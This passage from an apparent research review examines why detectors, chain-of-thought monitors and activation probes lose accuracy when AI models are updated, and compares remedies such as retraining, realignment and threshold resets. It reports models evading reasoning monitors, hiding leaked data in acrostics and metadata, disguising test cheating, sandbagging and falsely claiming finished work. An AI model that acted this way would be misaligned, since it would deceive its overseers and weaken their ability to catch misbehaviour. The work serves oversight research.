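A new model can weaken a detector more than a new sampling temperature can. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) studied 23 models that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model rewrote 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT by reducing each one to key points and then expanding these into a new abstract. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on the rewrites and set every threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

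Detectors trained on the model they were screening caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models and tested on its next one still caught at least 85% for 18 of the 20 new models, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Since the matched detectors did so well, nearly all of this loss is regret, meaning that training on the new model would have avoided it.

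A detector's age was a poor guide to its accuracy. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 onward, but one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those by Qwen3.8. Training on a model from the same company didn't help much either. A detector trained on a late-2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, while the GPT-4 detector caught 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4.

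Vocabulary accounts for much of this pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno counted how often each model used each word and compared the resulting distributions, *P* and *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q).

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for models that share no words. The rank correlation between JSD and recall, averaged over both directions of each pair, was −0.85, so detectors transferred best between models with similar vocabularies. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were furthest from their nearest predecessors. The correlation supports prediction 3 (that similar updates do less damage) better than the probe experiments did, and a developer can measure the divergence as soon as a new model is available.

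Other studies found smaller losses. In *RAID*, the threshold-based detectors that needed no training often worked on several models. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) reports that trained essay detectors transferred well in both directions among several GPT models. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested language models that were prompted to detect generated text but not trained to do so. Their average accuracy ranged from 80% on text by Llama 3.3 to 72.8% on text by Claude Opus 4.7, and text from the newest generation of models was the hardest to detect. Because these detectors had not been fitted to an older model, the decline suggests that newer text is harder for this method, not that the detectors were out of date.

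The text results very clearly support the first half of prediction 1, that losses will be uneven. Most new models made little difference, and two defeated the detector. The evidence for asymmetry is weaker. Sampling settings produced asymmetric losses, but the worst failures between model versions often occurred in both directions. Detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, and the GPT-4 detector caught about as few of GPT-5.4's. Nakajima and Mizuno compared 104 pairs of models from the same company. The older model's detector caught fewer than half of the newer model's rewrites in 47 pairs, and the newer model's detector caught fewer than half of the older model's in 41.

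Their results also qualify prediction 6, that training on a mix of sources protects a monitor on those sources. A detector trained on all 23 models missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although its training data included rewrites from that model. Running 23 separate detectors and flagging any text that at least one of them flagged cut the misses to 1.4%, but it also flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts.

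### Does the model matter more than the topic?

Prediction 2 is that changes in how a model produces its outputs hurt detection more than changes of topic. In *RAID*, a detector trained only on GPT-2 text caught between 96% and 99.6% of GPT-2's texts in each of five genres, including news, books and reviews. In the same genres, it caught only 25% to 70% of the texts by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Mistral. This strongly supports the prediction, although the detector's training data covered many subjects, so the genres weren't entirely new to it.

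A commercial detector, Pangram, gives similar results. Nakajima and Mizuno found that it flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. The share of rewrites it missed varied more between models, from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, than between scientific fields, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. Pangram did best on GPT-5, one of the two models on which the other detectors' performance had collapsed, so a new model that defeats one detector may be easy for another to detect.

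RADAR, another detector in *RAID*, is an exception. It caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but 0.4% of its reviews. Dubois and colleagues also found a larger loss with a new collection of human news than from most changes among ordinary sampling settings. For machine-text detection, prediction 2 therefore holds for most changes of model but not for small changes of sampling.

### Monitors of written reasoning

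Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers often have a second language model read it for signs of misbehaviour. They usually prompt this monitor rather than train it, so it isn't tied to one checkpoint as a probe is. But it works only if the new model still writes down what it is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists several ways this could stop. Heavy reinforcement learning may no longer reward readable reasoning, training may indirectly penalise incriminating thoughts, and new architectures may let models reason without words.

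In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored well on both, which was an encouraging early result.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether a monitor can detect sabotage, sandbagging and false reports of completed work. The monitor's score was its recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases it correctly left unflagged. Random guessing scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so it can be compared across models.

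Guan and colleagues also varied reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before answering. The monitor generally did better when the reasoning was longer, so a developer who lowers the effort to save money may weaken the monitor without changing the model's weights. They suggest running a smaller model at higher effort instead, which can match the larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it costs more. Some lies left no trace in the reasoning because they took no planning. For example, a model whose tools had failed could claim to have finished the task.

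In these tests, reinforcement learning did not materially reduce the monitor's score. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that an apparent fall in its sandbagging score was a statistical artefact. Late in training, the model had almost stopped sandbagging, but the test was counting ordinary wrong answers as deliberate ones, so the monitor appeared to miss sandbagging that hadn't happened.

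OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does report a real decline with a later model. The same monitor did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, whether it read the reasoning alone or everything the model produced. This was mostly because GPT-6 Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. One likely reason is that it needs to write less. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

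The losses again varied by test. On SHADE-Arena and two other tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar, longer lengths. The gap remained on a test of destructive actions and on one in which a patient's own opinion swayed the model's diagnosis. In the diagnosis test, GPT-6 Astra gave a plausible medical rationale without mentioning the patient's influence.

In steganalysts' terms, most of this decline is a rise in intrinsic difficulty, because even a better monitor can't find evidence that the model never wrote down. A smaller part looks like regret. On impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to describe its cheating as a way around the rules, while GPT-6 Astra described the same behaviour as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI attributes most of the gap on short reasoning in these tasks to the monitor's threshold for flagging misbehaviour, which a developer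 could adjust.

A monitor that saw only the models' actions did better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the reason was not always reassuring. In one SHADE-Arena task, both models smuggled out confidential figures. GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in acrostics, captions and image metadata, while GPT-6 Astra put them in conspicuous encoded comments, which were easier to detect. This is a stego-scheme mismatch that helped the monitor.

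In these comparisons, no one told the model to avoid detection. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do this, the model could sometimes evade its monitors. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

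## Which remedies work for AI monitors?

When a monitor no longer works well on a new model, the developer can retrain the monitor, convert the new model's activations into a form the old monitor can use, or adjust only the monitor's threshold. The choice depends mostly on what data the developer can get from the new model. The table lists the most demanding remedy first.

| Remedy | What it needs from the new model | Closest remedy in steganalysis |
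|---|---|---|
| Retrain the probe | Labelled examples of harmless and bad behaviour | Training on the true source |
| Realign the activations | Activations for unlabelled prompts that the old model has also read | Domain adaptation |
| Average the probes of several older models | The same, for each older model | Mixed training |
| Describe each prompt by its distance from fixed "anchor" prompts | Activations for the anchors | Features that change little between sources |
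| Reset the threshold | Harmless examples | Centring |

### Retraining

Retraining on the new model removes a probe's regret, just as training on the true source does in steganalysis. In Duan's experiments, retraining recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC. Retraining a monitor of harmful requests is easy because the developer can reuse the old labelled prompts. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, look for ways to move a probe without labels, but they advise retraining whenever the labelled texts still exist. They recommend label-free transfer for developers who have deleted the texts, can't share them for privacy reasons or never owned them.

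They also measured how many labelled examples a retrained probe needs to match one moved without labels. It needed at most 4 to tell dangerous requests from safe ones that only sound dangerous, about 20 each to detect harmful requests and false statements, and 57 to recognise hard mathematics problems. A few dozen trustworthy labels can therefore be more useful than a clever transfer method, but even those may be hard to get for deception monitors.

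Some training methods make frequent refitting necessary. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to lower a probe's score. A frozen probe can become unreliable during this training because its score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. The researchers compare the frozen probe with one trained for a few more steps after each change to the model, and with one trained from scratch each time.

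### Realigning the activations

To realign a monitor, the developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models. For prompt *i*, let *hᵢ* be the old model's activations and *hᵢ*′ the new model's. The developer then looks for a matrix *A* that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible, for example by minimising

Σᵢ ‖*A hᵢ*′ − *hᵢ*‖².

The old probe scores a new prompt by computing *w* · (*A h*′). This equals (*A*ᵀ*w*) · *h*′, so the developer can calculate *A*ᵀ*w* once and use it as the new probe direction. Running the realigned monitor takes no more compute than running the old one.

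If *A* reverses the 60-degree rotation in the earlier worked example, recall rises from 9.2% back to 37%. This works only if misbehaviour has moved in the same way as the prompts used to fit *A*.

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update and layer. In 105, the probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. Personal-data monitors accounted for 51 of the repairs, harmful-request monitors for 27, high-stakes monitors for 24 and refusal-compliance monitors for 9. As controls, Duan tried random rotations and maps fitted on wrongly paired prompts. Both made the probes much worse, so the improvement depended on pairing the prompts correctly.

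The perfect score is partly due to a lenient rule. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or climbed back above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.86 to 0.68 and recovered to 0.71 would pass, although it had regained only a sixth of the loss. The recovered AUROCs are better evidence. Realigned personal-data probes had a typical AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, depending on the update, against 0.855 before any update. For harmful requests the figures were 0.954 to 0.958, against 0.951. Most repaired probes must therefore have passed the rule easily, though typical values can hide a few that barely passed. The figures may also be slightly inflated, because they are for the best label-free method in each case. Shire and Kim also point out that Duan doesn't specify how to fit *A*.

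Duan's sequence of remedies included score calibration, which no probe needed. But Duan judged every repair by AUROC, which doesn't change when an adjustment keeps the scores in the same order. Calibration of that kind could therefore never have counted as a repair, so the result doesn't show that the old thresholds still worked.

Shire and Kim realigned the probes in 27 tests and kept the old threshold, which should have flagged 1% of harmless prompts. With a map fitted by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), the false-alarm rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a map that could only rotate the activations, it was off by that much in 13. None of the realigned probes met Duan's criteria for staleness. A developer who realigns a monitor should therefore also reset its threshold.

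Realignment doesn't always work as well as it did for Duan. In a concurrent study that Shire and Kim describe, realignment closed much of the gap between frozen and retrained probes on OLMo-3 and Qwen3-4B, but it sometimes performed worse than the retrained probe and sometimes worse than even the frozen one.

### Moving a probe to a different model

A replacement from another company may have a different number of dimensions, in which case the old probe can't read its activations at all. Alpman and Altun tested such moves between six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, which gave 30 ordered pairs. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each pair, they:

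1. ran 600 neutral sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, through both models;
2. recorded the activations at the last token, 60% of the way through each model's layers, and subtracted each model's average;
3. found the rotation that brought the old model's activations closest to the new model's;
4. applied this rotation to the old probe's direction and used the result on the new model.

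The third step is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. Let *X* contain the old model's centred activations and *Y* the new model's, with one row per sentence. The singular value decomposition of *Y*ᵀ*X* is *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, and the best rotation is *R* = *UV*ᵀ. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, but this one does so only within the directions that the 600 sentences cover.

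The table gives AUROCs for the 12 pairs that Alpman and Altun tested first. Anthropic used difference-of-means probes on its sleeper agents, but probes are more often fitted with logistic regression.

| What the probe detects | New model's own difference-of-means probe | Transferred difference of means | Transferred logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Dangerous requests among safe lookalikes | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.911 |
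| Hard mathematics problems | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.705 |
| True and false statements | 0.873 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| Sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The transferred difference-of-means probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the new model's AUROC above chance on the first three tasks, and 86% on true and false statements. The other 18 pairs gave similar results on these four tasks.

In an independent check, Sadeghi and Becker (2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*) moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using a regression map fitted on neutral text. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of their original AUROC margin above chance.

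When a developer updates a model several times, keeping a copy of the original and mapping each new version directly back to it is safer than applying one map after another. When Alpman and Altun chained two rotations fitted on different sentences, the typical probe kept at least 95.7% of the above-chance AUROC that a direct transfer gave, but the worst chain kept only 47%.

### Labels that depend on the model's own behaviour

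Given a prompt in which the user favours an answer, the sycophancy probes predict whether the model will switch to it. Logistic probes trained on the new model had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for those transferred from the old model. One reason is that a transferred probe partly predicts which prompts would have made the old model switch, and the new model may not switch on the same prompts.

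To separate this disagreement from the damage done by the rotation, Alpman and Altun ran the old model's probe on the old model's activations and scored its predictions against the new model's labels. This step involves no translation, so any loss comes from the two models behaving differently. The further loss after the rotation comes from the probe's direction. The two models' labels matched on 78% of the prompts. Disagreement explained 64% of the total loss for logistic probes and 31% for difference-of-means probes, which lost much less. On prompts where the user's view contradicted both models' usual answers, it explained about half of the loss for logistic probes and 98% for difference-of-means probes. The test covered only four models and 32 claims, so the exact shares are uncertain.

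Label-free transfer therefore seems to work best on the monitors that are easiest to retrain. The sycophancy result may understate how well transfer works for deception monitors that read the response. Such a monitor has to detect a lie as the model tells it, so the two models need not lie in response to the same prompts. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe trained on a Qwen model also works on Phi-3 and SmolLM2. But the lies in that study came from prompt templates such as role-play, which largely fix the label in advance, so they resemble properties of the prompt more than lies a model tells without being prompted to.

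### Why better-fitting maps did worse

Alpman and Altun also tried ridge regression, a rotation of rescaled activations, and several nonlinear maps, including neural networks. All of them reproduced the activations for unseen neutral sentences more accurately than a plain rotation but produced worse probes. When Alpman and Altun increased the number of sentences to 20,000, the plain rotation still had the highest average AUROC on the four tasks other than sycophancy, at 0.891, compared with 0.849 to 0.875 for the alternatives they tested at that size.

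The explanation is that the flexible maps fit neutral text by shrinking the directions it hardly uses. About 97% of the variation in the neutral activations lies in a quarter of the directions, so a regression can reduce its error by reproducing those well and shrinking the rest towards zero. On average, ridge regression multiplied the directions in the top quarter by 0.88 and those in the bottom quarter by 0.12. A probe that had given equal weight to one direction from each group would then give the first about seven times as much weight as the second. Monitors may need the directions that are shrunk. About 40% of the strength of the probe for hard mathematics problems lay outside the top quarter, as did 20% of the strength of the probe for true and false statements. A rotation avoids this problem because it can't shrink some directions more than others.

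*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found the same pattern with models trained separately on different languages. More flexible maps reconstructed the activations better, but a rotation was better at matching sentences with their translations.

Logistic probes have a related weakness. Let Δμ be the difference between the two classes' average activations, Σ the covariance within the classes, and *v* the average variance per dimension. Alpman and Altun compared probes of the form

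*w* = ((1 − γ)Σ + γ*v*I)⁻¹ Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. At γ = 1, this is the difference of means. As γ falls, the probe gives more weight to directions in which the training examples vary little, much as logistic regression does with weak regularisation. On a single model this often helps, because a small difference stands out when there is little noise.

However, low-variance directions match poorly between models, and a few hundred examples are not enough to estimate them reliably. When Alpman and Altun trained probes on two halves of the same data, the cosine similarity between the probes' directions was below 0.2 at γ = 0.3 and at least 0.78 at γ = 1.

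As with steganalysts' features, the settings that worked best on the original model were not the ones that worked best after transfer. For true and false statements, raising γ from 0.9 to 1 lowered the AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it slightly after transfer, from 0.81 to 0.82. With γ fixed at 0.1, increasing the training set from 30 examples to 300 raised the AUROC on the original model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it after transfer from 0.72 to 0.62. This supports prediction 4, that accuracy on one source does not reliably predict accuracy on the next. A developer who tunes a probe only for accuracy on the current model may pick one that transfers badly.

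Logistic probes scored higher than difference-of-means probes (0.835 against 0.781) in a test on unfamiliar prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a model. The choice of neutral text mattered more than the choice of probe in this test. Alpman and Altun replaced the 600 SQuAD sentences with an equal mixture of prose, code, dialogue and text in ten languages, which raised the logistic score to 0.944 and the difference-of-means score to 0.887. The mixture also worked better than 5,000 SQuAD sentences, so variety was more useful than quantity, as it was when Abecidan and colleagues chose pipelines for their training mixes.

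### Averaging over several models

The same study includes the closest test of mixed training for activation monitors. Alpman and Altun treated each of the six models in turn as the new one. Each time, they left out the new model's whole family, rotated the remaining models' difference-of-means probes into the new model's coordinates, and averaged the directions. The table gives the median AUROC over the six models.

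| Task | One old model | Average of several old models | New model's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.979 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Dangerous requests among safe lookalikes | 0.967 | 0.976 | 0.980 |
| True and false statements | 0.808 | 0.821 | 0.865 |
| Hard mathematics problems | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.780 |

Averaging probes from old models closed between 38% and 46% of the gap between a single transferred probe and the new model's own probe on the last three tasks. These figures exclude models on which a single transferred probe already did better than the model's own. Adding a second family of old models helped more than adding a third. Averaging probably works because each probe reflects some peculiarities of its own model, and these partly cancel out.

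Besides averaging directions, Alpman and Altun tried mixed training itself, fitting a single logistic probe to the pooled, rotated activations. The probe reached 0.847 on true and false statements, better than averaging, but only 0.922 on the safe lookalikes and 0.741 on mathematics problems.

Prediction 6 was that mixed training would protect a monitor on the sources in the mix, but less reliably on others. The evidence partly supports it. The main exception within the mix is the text detector that missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though it was trained on them. Beyond the mix, probes did better than the image experiments suggested. The averaged probes worked on model families left out of their training, and Kumar's style-varied training carried over to new styles. But the averaged probes were tested on properties of prompts, and Kumar's tests used new styles of the same lie.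 Nobody seems to have trained a misbehaviour monitor on several kinds of fine-tuning and then tested it on a kind left out of the mix, as the prediction requires.

### Comparing prompts with shared anchors

A developer can also avoid translating between models by describing each example in terms that every model shares. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, by Bakker and Louizos, uses a fixed set of 300 or 600 anchor prompts for this. If *u* is an example's activations and *v* an anchor's, the angle between them is

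arccos(*u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)).

The probe takes the list of angles to all the anchors as input instead of the activations. This list has the same length and meaning for every model. If two models' activations differ only by a rotation, their angles are identical. The main version first joins the activations from all layers into one long list, so nobody has to match layers between models.

Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one model and ran them on another without labels from the second. They chose the source model by testing its probe on the other models for which they had labels, much as steganalysts choose among source-matched detectors. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own anchored probe. The 85% figure comes from the safety task, which matters most here because the probe read the model's own responses and a safety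 classifier labelled them. On that task, AUROC fell from 0.949 with the model's own probe to 0.864 with the transferred probe on one set of prompts, and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another.

In a related task, the probe read the model's activations while the model answered a question about the safety of its own response. On one dataset, transfer lowered AUROC from 0.941 to 0.840. Recall at a 10% false-alarm rate fell further, from 82% to 61%.

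The method failed on some models. Probes transferred to GPT-OSS-20B scored only 0.575 and 0.669 on the two sets of safety prompts, though the first figure is unreliable because few of the newer models' responses were unsafe. On predicting whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, transferred probes scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.787, so the signal was present but the transferred probes could not detect it. Transfer also tended to fail on models that were bad at the task themselves.

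Bakker and Louizos also tested ordinary updates. They trained probes to separate dangerous requests from safe lookalikes on two Qwen2.5 models, then fine-tuned the models on refusals. The table shows the range of changes in the probes' AUROC over four updates per model.

| Model | Standard probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.080 to −0.098 | −0.040 to −0.074 | −0.033 to −0.042 |
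| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.048 to −0.081 | −0.065 to −0.130 | −0.001 to −0.012 |

The six-layer anchored probe held up best, but the anchors may not be the reason. On the larger model, single-layer anchored probes usually lost more than standard ones. Much of the benefit could come from using six layers, but the comparison doesn't include a six-layer standard probe.

These probes compared the updated model's activations with the anchors' activations from before the update. Rerunning the anchors through the updated model should cancel any rotation that affects anchors and test prompts alike. This roughly halved the losses of one-layer probes on the larger model, but it didn't reliably help the six-layer probes and sometimes hurt them. Rotation therefore can't fully explain what fine-tuning did to these probes.

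Alpman and Altun compared the two approaches across their 30 pairs and four tasks. Rotated logistic probes had a median AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.712 for anchored ones. For difference-of-means probes, the medians were 0.878 and 0.706. But they used the SQuAD sentences as anchors, whereas Bakker and Louizos took theirs from the monitor's own training data. Text from the task also improves rotations, so a fairer comparison would use task data for both. A rotation looks like the better choice when only neutral text is available, and it takes much less computation to run.

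### Resetting the threshold

A probe that still ranks examples well may need only a new threshold. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and set the threshold to flag 1% of them. In all nine tests of this repair, the average false-alarm rate on other harmless prompts returned to within 2% of its target.

Setting a new threshold removes any recall that came from the looser one. The Mistral update that raised false alarms from about 1% to 15% also raised recall from 39.6% to 79.1%. With the new threshold, recall fell to 35.1%, slightly below its level before the update. On a second dataset, recall was 71.3% originally and 62.6% after the repair. In the other tests, it stayed close to its old level or rose.

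A developer can also use the stored prompts to check whether the threshold needs resetting. Shire and Kim calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores under each model, then used the normal distribution to estimate how many scores would exceed the old threshold. Flagging probes for which this estimate at least doubled or halved caught 92% of those whose false-alarm rate had actually changed that much, compared with 2% for a check based on Duan's AUROC criteria. It wrongly flagged 10% of the remaining probes.

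Live traffic is a riskier substitute for stored harmless prompts. Shire and Kim tried setting the threshold after an update so that the same share of all traffic scored above it as before. This worked while harmful requests stayed at 1% of traffic. When they rose to 5%, the method could not distinguish the extra harmful requests from a change in the scores, so it raised the threshold, which cut recall to between 21% and 32%. Centring has the same weakness in steganalysis.

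Even if the prompts used to set a threshold are all harmless, they have to resemble the ones the monitor will see. Thresholds often fail to keep their false-alarm rate on other harmless traffic, an ability *Beyond AUROC* (2026) calls "calibration transfer". In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of ordinary chats flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, and it flagged 31% of safe prompts that sounded dangerous. The new model's own probe flagged 27% of them, so the move between models was not the main cause.

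With enough matching examples, a developer can reset every threshold at once. In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, Berlin (2026) refits the relation between score and false-alarm rate for each new release of a security detector, so that a given score always corresponds to the same rate. In one test, the relative error was at most 2.3% for false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

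### How many harmless examples are enough?

After setting a threshold, a developer can check its false-alarm rate by running the monitor on harmless transcripts. If the false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent harmless transcripts raise no alarm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 299, this is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So if 299 harmless transcripts raise no alarm, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If one transcript raises an alarm, the developer needs 473 transcripts in total to reach the same conclusion. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 transcripts without an alarm.

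The developer has to choose the threshold before looking at these transcripts, and the transcripts have to be a random sample of the traffic that the monitor will face. Hundreds of transcripts from one user wouldn't count as independent. The monitor's true rate also has to be well below 1% for it to be likely to pass. A monitor with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass only 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass about 74% of the time.

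Recall can't be checked as easily. A developer can set the threshold of any probe, however bad, so that it flags about 5% of harmless prompts. Alpman and Altun calibrated several transferred probes this way on the safe lookalikes. All had a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but the rotated difference-of-means probe caught 81% of the dangerous requests, the rotated logistic probe 51% and an anchored logistic probe 6%. Without labelled dangerous requests, a developer could not have known which probes caught more of them.

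The arithmetic for recall is less demanding. If a monitor catches all of 29 independent examples of misbehaviour, the developer can be 95% confident that its recall is above 90%. But the new model must have produced those examples, and they must be the kind of misbehaviour the monitor is meant to catch. The developer can take harmful requests from an old test set. For deception, 29 role-played lies would only show that the monitor catches role-played lies.
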